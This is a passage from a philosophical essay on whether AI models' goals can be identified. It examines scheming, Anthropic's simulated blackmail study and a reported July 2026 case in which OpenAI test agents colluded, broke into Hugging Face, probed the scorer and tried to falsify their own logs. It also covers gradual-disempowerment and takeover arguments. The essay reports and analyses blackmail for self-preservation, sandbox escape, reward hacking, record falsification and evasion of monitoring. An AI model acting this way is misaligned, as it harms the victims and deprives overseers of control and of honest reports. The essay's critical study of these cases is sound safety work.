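The audit suggests that claims about a model's goals can be tested, at least when the objective was planted. This counts against Belrose and Pope's complaint that goal realism leads only to "unfalsifiable speculation" about a model's inner motives. Someone who said that the model was trying to please reward models could have predicted that it would exploit mistakes that training never rewarded it for exploiting, and that prediction could have been wrong. But a reductionist can describe the result equally well as the discovery of a disposition and some of the mechanism behind it. The task was also easier than finding a schemer would be, because the researchers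 had put descriptions of the mistakes into the training data, where the teams could look for them. An objective that arose by accident wouldn't come with such documents.

### Scheming without goals

Perhaps the argument could do without goals. Here is a version that mentions none:

> The model would act harmfully if it judged that it could succeed.

Belrose and Pope should not object in principle. In a footnote, they say that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour "in some possible scenario", because a difference that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. If so, a full account of what the model would do in every possible scenario would include everything that matters about a hidden goal. A reductionist who thinks that models are bundles of habits still has to ask whether one of those habits is to behave differently when there is something to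 gain.

The word "judged" brings back part of the problem, because observers could disagree about what a model judges just as they could about what it wants. The claim could instead be that the model would act harmfully when the information it had received indicated that it would succeed. An experimenter can change that information and see whether the behaviour changes, or look inside the network for something that tracks the chance of success and affects what the model does. The experimenter must still specify which actions count as harmful, but this is the usual choice of frame.

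This version covers more than scheming. Carlsmith points out that a model that cared only about its reward in the current episode might try to seize control if that would raise its reward. A model that had never planned anything might do the same, like a previously honest cashier who takes money when somebody leaves the safe open. This breadth is mostly an advantage for safety, because the harm doesn't depend on how long the model had been waiting.

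But the restatement leaves out the original argument's explanation of why the model behaves well in training, and the consequences of that explanation. If the model behaves well as part of a plan, better information about how training works should change its behaviour, whereas a model with good habits might carry on as before. The final goal may also matter later, even if it doesn't matter in training. A model that wanted a modest amount of something might accept an offer that a model with unlimited ambitions would refuse.

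Without goals, the restatement also loses the original reason for expecting scheming, which was that most goals lead to it. One could try counting dispositions instead, but the result would depend on how they were divided up, and there are many ways to do that. The case for taking the disposition seriously would have to come from what training rewards, how similar models have behaved, or what people find inside them. The simulated blackmail experiments are evidence about how similar models behave, although people disagree about what they show.

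### What would make a model safe to release

To call a model safe, a developer has to show that it wouldn't act harmfully in the situations it will meet after release, including those in which its information suggests that harmful actions would work. The developer doesn't have to identify the model's one true goal.

Passing a test is evidence of this only if a dangerous model would be less likely to pass. Take Carlsmith's 25% as the starting probability that a model is a schemer, and suppose that honest models always pass:

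| Chance that a schemer passes the test | Chance that a model which passed is a schemer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 3% |

In the top row, the developer has learned nothing from the test, and more questions or more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. More examples of good behaviour therefore can't settle the argument, so it matters whether auditors can read a model's internal activity well enough to catch what conversations with it don't reveal.

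Rajcic and Søgaard compare the realistic simulations they favour to pilot training, where dangerous dispositions should be discovered before a real flight. They recognise that a simulation's value depends on how closely it resembles real use, which will keep changing. A schemer makes the problem worse, because it might behave differently if it could tell that it was in a simulation. A simulation can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that a model is safe.

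The restated claim is conditional, which suggests another approach. A developer who can't rule out the disposition can try to make harmful actions fail by limiting what the model can reach and having people or other software check its work. This requires knowing about the safeguards and the model's abilities, but not about what the model wants. Carlsmith thinks a cautious schemer might even be useful. If it behaved exactly as people wanted until it saw an obvious chance of success, it could meanwhile do enough good work on security and alignment that the chance never came.

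## Harmful acts with disputed motives: simulated blackmail and the July 2026 break-in

The reply that harm is harm however it is described should be most convincing when an AI system has already done something harmful. In 2025, experimenters found that many models would blackmail a fictional company executive, and in July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into a real company. The main facts of both cases are fairly clear, but people have explained them very differently.

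### Blackmail without a victim

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first described the blackmail in a report on Claude Opus 4. According to its account, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

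Anthropic then tested 16 models, including some from other companies. According to VentureBeat, leading models blackmailed a fictional executive at rates of 65% to 96% when the scenario combined a conflict of goals with a threat of replacement. Models also leaked defence blueprints and, in the most extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to someone's death. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, gave VentureBeat two possible motives for a model that harms its own company: to keep itself running or to do what it believes is its job.

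The simulated blackmail harmed no one, because the engineer, the executive and the affair were all invented. The argument that a victim suffers just as much whatever the model's motive therefore hardly applies. The experiments matter because of what they suggest about future behaviour, and describing harm is not enough to forecast it.

The blackmail rates don't depend on the model's motive. The word "blackmail" suggests that the model meant to pressure someone, but a cautious observer could count the same emails by saying only that the model wrote it would reveal the affair unless the company cancelled the plan to replace it.

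### Playing a part

The most direct explanation is that the models were protecting themselves or their goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) had offered another explanation two years earlier. A language model learns to continue text, so when a prompt describes a helpful assistant, the model continues as that assistant would. The conversation can then lead it to play a different character. Many science fiction stories feature AI systems that attack people to save themselves, and a model trained on those stories can continue one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened a user with blackmail as early as February 2023.

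Shanahan and colleagues compare the part a chatbot plays to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the person regenerates the last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, so it had not settled on an object at the start of the game.

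A model's motive might be like that object. After ten polite emails, a model could continue as a loyal assistant or as one that had been waiting for its chance, and there may be no fact about which it is until it writes more. The blackmail rates are consistent with this, because a model that blackmails in 80% of runs does something else in the rest, even though every run starts from the same emails. The rates are equally consistent with a model that always wants to survive but doesn't always choose blackmail.

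Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from their account. An agent that can send email or use a bank account can do damage while playing a part, and anyone it tricked into sending real money would hardly care that it was only acting. They think an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. This is the strongest form of the reply about harm, because it grants that the model has no motives of its own and the victim's loss is still no smaller.

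This account still leaves open how often a model would play that part, and for how long. A human blackmailer's motive usually lasts as long as he is threatened, but a model's part could change whenever the conversation does. The account also deals mainly with models trained only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues said it was unclear how well it would apply to models also trained with reinforcement learning, as today's agents are.

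### Leading the witness

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute suspect that researchers studying AI scheming produced much of the behavior they found. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace studied videos of a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him to make the right signs.

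Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about the blackmail study. They point out that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged, in their supplementary materials, that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield's group accepts that the study shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but thinks it provides little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. The group doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

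Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as if they had beliefs and desires. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as "hacks", since the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A plain bad move would then count as cheating, so an assumption about motive can affect even a simple count of what a system did. They still accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

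Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor playing a gangster. He can improvise convincing violence on stage, but this doesn't show what he believes or how he will behave elsewhere. That is reassuring about human actors because they have a life outside their roles. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a language model does not, and Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that models have no single identity. If so, a model working in a real office is still playing some part, and its employer needs to know what would make it play the blackmailer.

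Experimenters could test some of these explanations by changing the scenario. If the engineer had no say over the replacement, a model protecting itself would have no reason to threaten him, but a model continuing a familiar story might still do so. If they kept the conflict but removed everything that sounded like fiction, only the model continuing a story would have less reason to make threats. If they added an honest way to object, a model that had made threats only because the scenario steered it toward blackmail might use that option instead.

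These tests would not always distinguish a self-protecting model from one playing a self-interested villain. A model that played the villain well enough would also leave the powerless engineer alone. If it matched a self-protecting model in every other test too, nobody would need to know which it was.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control with a more innocuous scenario. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If it wavered as it does when told both to finish its work and to shut down, a survival motive would be a less plausible explanation for the shutdown result. The model would be no easier to shut down, but this finding would suggest that clearer instructions might help.

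### What the July agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code. Unlike the simulated blackmail, the break-in had a real victim, and no experimenter had written a story to provoke it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the break-in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

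The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string of text as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended.

OpenAI's own descriptions of the agents' actions depend on what counts as the goal. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the agents' assigned tasks. In its longer technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents acted "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". Both descriptions can be true if the task's goal was to show a particular skill and the agents' goal was to pass.

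OpenAI also says that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR disagrees about the main motive and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mostly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

The agents' earlier behaviour supports METR's account. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. They could have stopped there if they had only wanted answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had got each string. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings and passed.

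Dennett's intentional stance helps explain this behavior. An observer who supposes that the agents wanted to pass and had a false belief about the scorer can make sense of their several days of unnecessary work. The same supposition explains why many of them tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained successful small-scale tests of such falsification.

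METR's evidence about motives also has weaknesses. It asked an AI model to read the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour and label their reasons for joining. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting at the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
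| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's explanation therefore describes the main motive of a sizeable minority of the agents, and one of several motives for most of them.

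METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to assign the labels, and the same model was running about 5% of the attackers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent-sounding title, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. This is bias rather than observer-relativity, because METR's researchers could compare the title with the code and see the mistake.

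METR found agents writing that the attack was outside the task. One went ahead anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". Fortune (2026) was therefore partly wrong when it had written earlier, in late July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. So people can be mistaken about a motive even if motives are observer-relative, just as they can be mistaken about whether a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill.

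### One agent or seven hundred

A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that "the agent" had not been trying to break things. METR counted about 700 agents, nearly all copies of one unreleased research model. OpenAI calls them an "agent collective". These descriptions are compatible because the same agents can be counted as separate runs of a program, counted by model, or treated together as one actor.

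Whether an observer treats each agent or the whole group as the one pursuing a goal affects how well they can explain what happened. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results might help the others. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. This is hard to predict if each agent is assumed to have wanted only to pass its own test. Treating the group as the agent works better, but it doesn't explain every case. Another agent cancelled a similar experiment minutes before it finished because the experiment might have spoiled that agent's own result.

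Shanahan and colleagues asked whether a chatbot with a survival instinct would try to preserve the hardware, every running copy of the model or only the current conversation. The July agents that risked ending their own runs can't have put those runs above everything else. They may have been protecting something larger, or self-preservation may be the wrong explanation.

The boundary also matters for judging what such agents can do, because testing them one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

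### Which statements survive a change of description

| Statement | Does it depend on the description? |
|---|---|
| Agents copied private code from Hugging Face. | No |
| Hugging Face was a victim. | No |
| About 700 agents took part. | Only on what counts as an agent and as taking part |
| The model threatened to reveal the affair. | No |
| The model was trying to save itself. | Yes |
| The agents were after the scorer more than the answers. | Yes |
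| A single collective carried out the attack. | Yes |

The reply about harm works well for statements that do not depend on how the agents are described. Hugging Face could lock the agents out and repair its systems without knowing the agents' motives. For the other statements, the question is whether anyone has to make a decision that depends on them.

Stronger barriers between agents and the internet would help prevent another break-in whatever the agents' motive, as would better monitoring, and OpenAI is adding both. But some remedies would work for one motive and fail for another, so choosing them takes some knowledge of why this break-in happened. Hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents that could already produce the secret strings. Truthfully telling the agents that nobody would check their methods might have ended the attack sooner, but only by making it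 easier to cheat.

Removing the impossible tasks would probably help under either description. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Over part of one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. To correct that failure, developers need to know which behaviour they rewarded and how far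 it spread. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove such incidents and how those motives arose. The answer can be a pattern of behaviour with a known cause rather than a single true goal.

OpenAI's responsibility depends mainly on what its staff knew and did. A developer whose models have already broken out of a test environment has a duty to contain them, regardless of why they did so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests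 on 7 July.

The agents' motives would matter more in deciding whether to blame the agents themselves. METR notes that they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, which might excuse an individual agent but would not excuse OpenAI, since the agents that sent those messages were also OpenAI's.

### Would it happen elsewhere?

The rival descriptions differ most in their predictions about other situations. If the agents broke in because a hacking test had cast them as hackers, an office assistant running on the same model should be much safer. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the rate at which a model compromised outside systems more than a hundredfold. That supports the idea that a model's role matters a great deal. But if customers run a hundred times as many agents, a hundredfold reduction would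 leave the expected number of incidents unchanged.

Events in May also count against the idea that the hacking test was the whole explanation. OpenAI reports that one agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents it couldn't open, and tried to get around the block on internet access. Another needed a missing protein database and used someone's exposed Hugging Face login token to look for it. Neither task was about hacking. The description "looks for a way around when the intended route is closed" fits both these cases and the July attack, and leaves open whether the agent wants answers, a good score or something else.

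Summerfield and colleagues found the blackmail scenario contrived partly because it, too, blocked the intended way to reach the goal. In July 2026 the same condition arose by accident, so conditions that look artificial in an experiment can occur in ordinary work, especially when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

It doesn't follow that the July agents would have blackmailed anyone. One of them found a working email account and considered emailing a researcher to ask politely for access to a private dataset. It asked the other agents first, and METR found that one of them vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped it. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Someone who knew only that they were willing to break into a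 company's servers would probably have expected them to send the email.

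## Risk arguments that name no agent

METR's investigators tried to work out what goals the July agents were pursuing. Some arguments about AI risk would make that kind of inquiry unnecessary, because their premises don't mention any AI system's goals. If these arguments succeed, they do so whether or not an AI system's goals depend on the observer. But their details can still involve goals, sometimes those of a company or a government instead of a machine.

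### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also constrain them without meaning to, because institutions can't run without human work and cooperation. This constraint is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

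A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. A government that taxes workers has a reason to educate them, and it relies on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology tends to disappear if it ruins the communities that hold it.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace people at nearly all cognitive work. Most income would then no longer go to workers, governments would rely on taxes from AI profits, and automated police would not refuse orders. Their best real example is the rentier state, a government that relies on oil or other outside income and is less answerable to its citizens. The example is better evidence that people would lose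 influence than that they would lose their livelihoods, because a government can go on paying people it doesn't need.

Competition pushes companies and countries to replace human decision-makers with software. A company whose managers approve every decision will lose business to one that lets faster software decide, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. People speed this up when they stop training for jobs they think will vanish.

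One institution might rescue another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for revenue. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little say in what happens, and a more extreme one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either outcome requires only that people and institutions follow their local incentives, not "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs".

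### A walk to a restaurant

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, had already described how such a process could continue regardless of who took part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and she catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front may change along the way. Someone who wanted to keep one walker away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

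Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues even when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who does what. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than particular agents do.

Critch's main story, the "Production Web", has several versions. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep other companies from bypassing them. In every version, automated companies trade more and more with one another and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch thinks competitive pressure to produce would lead to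 this outcome by any of these routes.

The stories explain the idea well but are weak evidence for it, because Critch chose how each one ends. Whether real competition is so robust is an empirical question. He cites companies racing to lower their safety standards as an existing example, but also mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards.

Critch advises readers not to treat these processes as agents, although he sketches a definition under which they would count. By Soares's definition, the group wants to reach the restaurant, since it gets there despite obstacles. Calling the group an agent doesn't change the forecast, but it may affect which remedies people think of. Someone who blames the individual AI systems might try to give each of them a strong preference against harming people, while someone who blames competition might look for an agreement that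 reduces the pressure on everyone. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

### The paperclip program

The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes a different argument, about a single model that only predicts text. The model has no memory between runs and no wishes about the outside world, and it cannot think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt it for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all the code.

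The model answers the question with a program that tries many ideas at once. Training made the model good at answering questions, and this program is a good answer, so we don't need a hidden motive to explain it. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

The essay then describes other possible outcomes. The program might have crashed, or placed a lot of irritating orders for paperclips. But one run of the model might also have produced text pointing out that the separate programs weren't coordinating and suggesting a fix. Without the model itself becoming any cleverer, later programs might have learned to survive errors, spread to other computers and kept shared records, until one branch shut down the rest.

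According to the essay, the danger comes from how good the model's answers are, and good answers tend to use agents because agents are effective. If the user forbade the model to call itself, it could recommend using another model. If the user asked only for advice on running a factory, the advice might include a technology that could kill everyone. The essay compares this with the discovery of the secrets of DNA, which brought engineered viruses within reach even though the people who made it weren't trying to end the human race.

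The essay concedes that one could call the whole collection of programs an agent, and that even the first short program was one. So it removes the agent only from the beginning of the story. The program also contains its goal in plain words, as an instruction to every new run of the model to get the most paperclips by tomorrow. As with a model and its scaffold, whether an observer finds a goal depends on where they draw the boundary.

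The story still supports the conclusion that even if a developer could prove a model had no goals under any description, they would not know whether it was safe to run everything the model wrote. It is less clear how much danger this adds, because most of the harm in the story depends on a few lines of code growing into a self-improving network of programs, and the essay gives no evidence of how likely that is.

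### "Selects for" and "optimised"

Both kinds of argument use words that sound like goals. One can usually restate them as claims about which firms grow, what governments do or what would happen if someone followed an answer:

| Original idea | Restatement without a goal | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition selects for automation. | Firms that let software make more of their decisions grow faster than similar firms that don't. | Both kinds of firm grow equally fast. |
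| States come to pursue their own survival and power. | Governments that need their citizens less give way less often when citizens make demands. | Governments with large outside incomes give way as often as others. |
| An answer is strongly optimised for getting paperclips. | Following it would produce more paperclips than following nearly any other answer. | Ordinary answers do just as well. |

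To illustrate the first restatement, suppose two groups of firms each have half of an industry's sales. In one group, managers approve every decision, and sales grow by 2% a year. In the other, software makes the decisions, and sales grow by 5% a year. After 50 years, the automated firms have about 81% of sales. Nobody has to aim at this result, and anyone can check it by adding up the sales.

But the firms with human managers have also grown, to nearly 2.7 times their original size. People now run a smaller share of the industry but more of it than ever in absolute terms, so an observer who says they are losing power has to specify how power is measured. The observer also has to decide whether a firm that replaces its managers has survived or become a different firm. Critch's argument applies either way, because the decisions end up automated.

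Saying that automation is "selected for" also implies that it causes the firms' growth. If the automated firms are also the richest, their money might explain their growth instead. Fodor raised the same problem about a frog that snaps at flies. The flies are always small black dots, so it is unclear whether the frog was selected for snapping at flies or at black dots. For firms, the answer affects policy, because a tax on automation would do little to slow firms that were growing for some other reason. Researchers could investigate this by comparing rich and poor firms that automate.

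The restatement works less well for states. States rarely fail, unlike firms, so some kinds of state have much less opportunity to replace others. Governments may instead copy their rivals because officials are afraid of falling behind, but that explanation depends on what officials would choose, and they could choose differently.

Calling an answer "strongly optimised" means little without saying what it is optimised for, because any answer is the best possible one by some measure. Training might have made the model very good at sounding helpful but only moderately good at getting paperclips. Once an observer has specified the measure and the other answers to compare it with, one can test how well the answer works. The essay's argument also depends on the claim that more effective answers tend to have more dangerous side effects. Researchers could look for this by having experts rate how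 effective each plan in a large set is and how dangerous its side effects are, without attributing goals to the model.

Some other passages are harder to restate without goals. Critch writes that the companies' "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters shaped by training. Kulveit, replying to a critic, calls states and large corporations "superagents" and says that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that "memeplexes/superagents" (roughly, sets of ideas that spread through people and shape what they do together) are already developing AI to a large extent.

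Some of this can also be restated as claims one could test. "The ministry's AI serves the ministry" might mean that the AI would follow standing procedure even if the minister ordered it to do something else. But the ministry's interests are harder to use for predicting what would happen in a crisis unlike any before. Several possible interests will fit the ministry's past behaviour and lead to different predictions about the crisis, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did for the CoinRun agent.

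### Could people change course?

A power-seeking AI might stop people from correcting it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson asks why people wouldn't notice what was happening and fix it if nothing resists correction. He expects a gradual problem to become easier to understand as it develops, and thinks people could use powerful AI to help solve it. If everyone were losing everything, they would all have a very strong reason to act.

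Davidson also doubts that people would lose their economic power. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the people who own capital. If they did earn wages, governments could tax them. He accepts that a few people might end up with nearly all the power, but he doesn't see how those few would lose it too. He thinks that only dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies, and that honest AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. He guesses that, if developers had solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

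Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it, and that formal power may not remain real power. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of a gradual and peaceful loss of control, although it still shows that someone can hold formal power without real power.

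A better reply is that the resistance could come from people. In the third version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the automated companies without fighting the companies and everyone who depends on them. The goals that matter here belong to shareholders, customers and officials. Even someone who thinks goals are only useful descriptions can predict that many people will defend their incomes.

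Davidson's point about agreement remains. A critic of Critch's story asked why an automated chief executive that served its board wouldn't warn the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board might have told it to stop checking in, because meetings slowed the company down. The boards might all want everyone to slow down, but fail to reach an agreement. Better advice could make such agreements easier or help each side get around them. Nobody has yet seen enough negotiations between well-advised parties to know which effect would be stronger.

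People who stand to lose from automation also have goals. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

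Kulveit and colleagues think AI-run security forces could make protest ineffective, and they expect countries that hold back to fall behind. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, so his examples show that people resist but not that they succeed. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and they would make it even harder to change course.

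Davidson tried to construct a stronger version of the argument himself. In it, people increasingly choose AI systems that flatter them and hide bad news. To compete, everyone has to use systems that provide a little value and divert more than 99% of the resources to what the systems want. He finds this coherent, but it brings AI goals back into the argument. Saying instead that the resources go to activities no person values describes the loss equally well, but it doesn't explain why the systems would keep spending resources on them.

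### Slow losses and sudden ones

Arguments like these can support a forecast that people will gradually lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose checking this by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. Neither measurement requires identifying a system's goal. But describing the process doesn't establish how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and estimates differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's doubts.

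The arguments also can't show that one system would suddenly take over. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and stresses that no single agent or defining event causes it. A company might let software make all its purchasing decisions for ten years without learning whether the software would ever break into a bank's computers.

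A disaster without a power-seeking agent could still be sudden. Critch imagines two countries that each set up a system to detect attacks and respond with total retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. The result is the same if people receive the false alarm and carry out standing orders to retaliate. No machine takes over in either version. Anyone forecasting a takeover would still need to say what a particular system would do if it had the chance, as Carlsmith tries to do with his premises about power-seeking.
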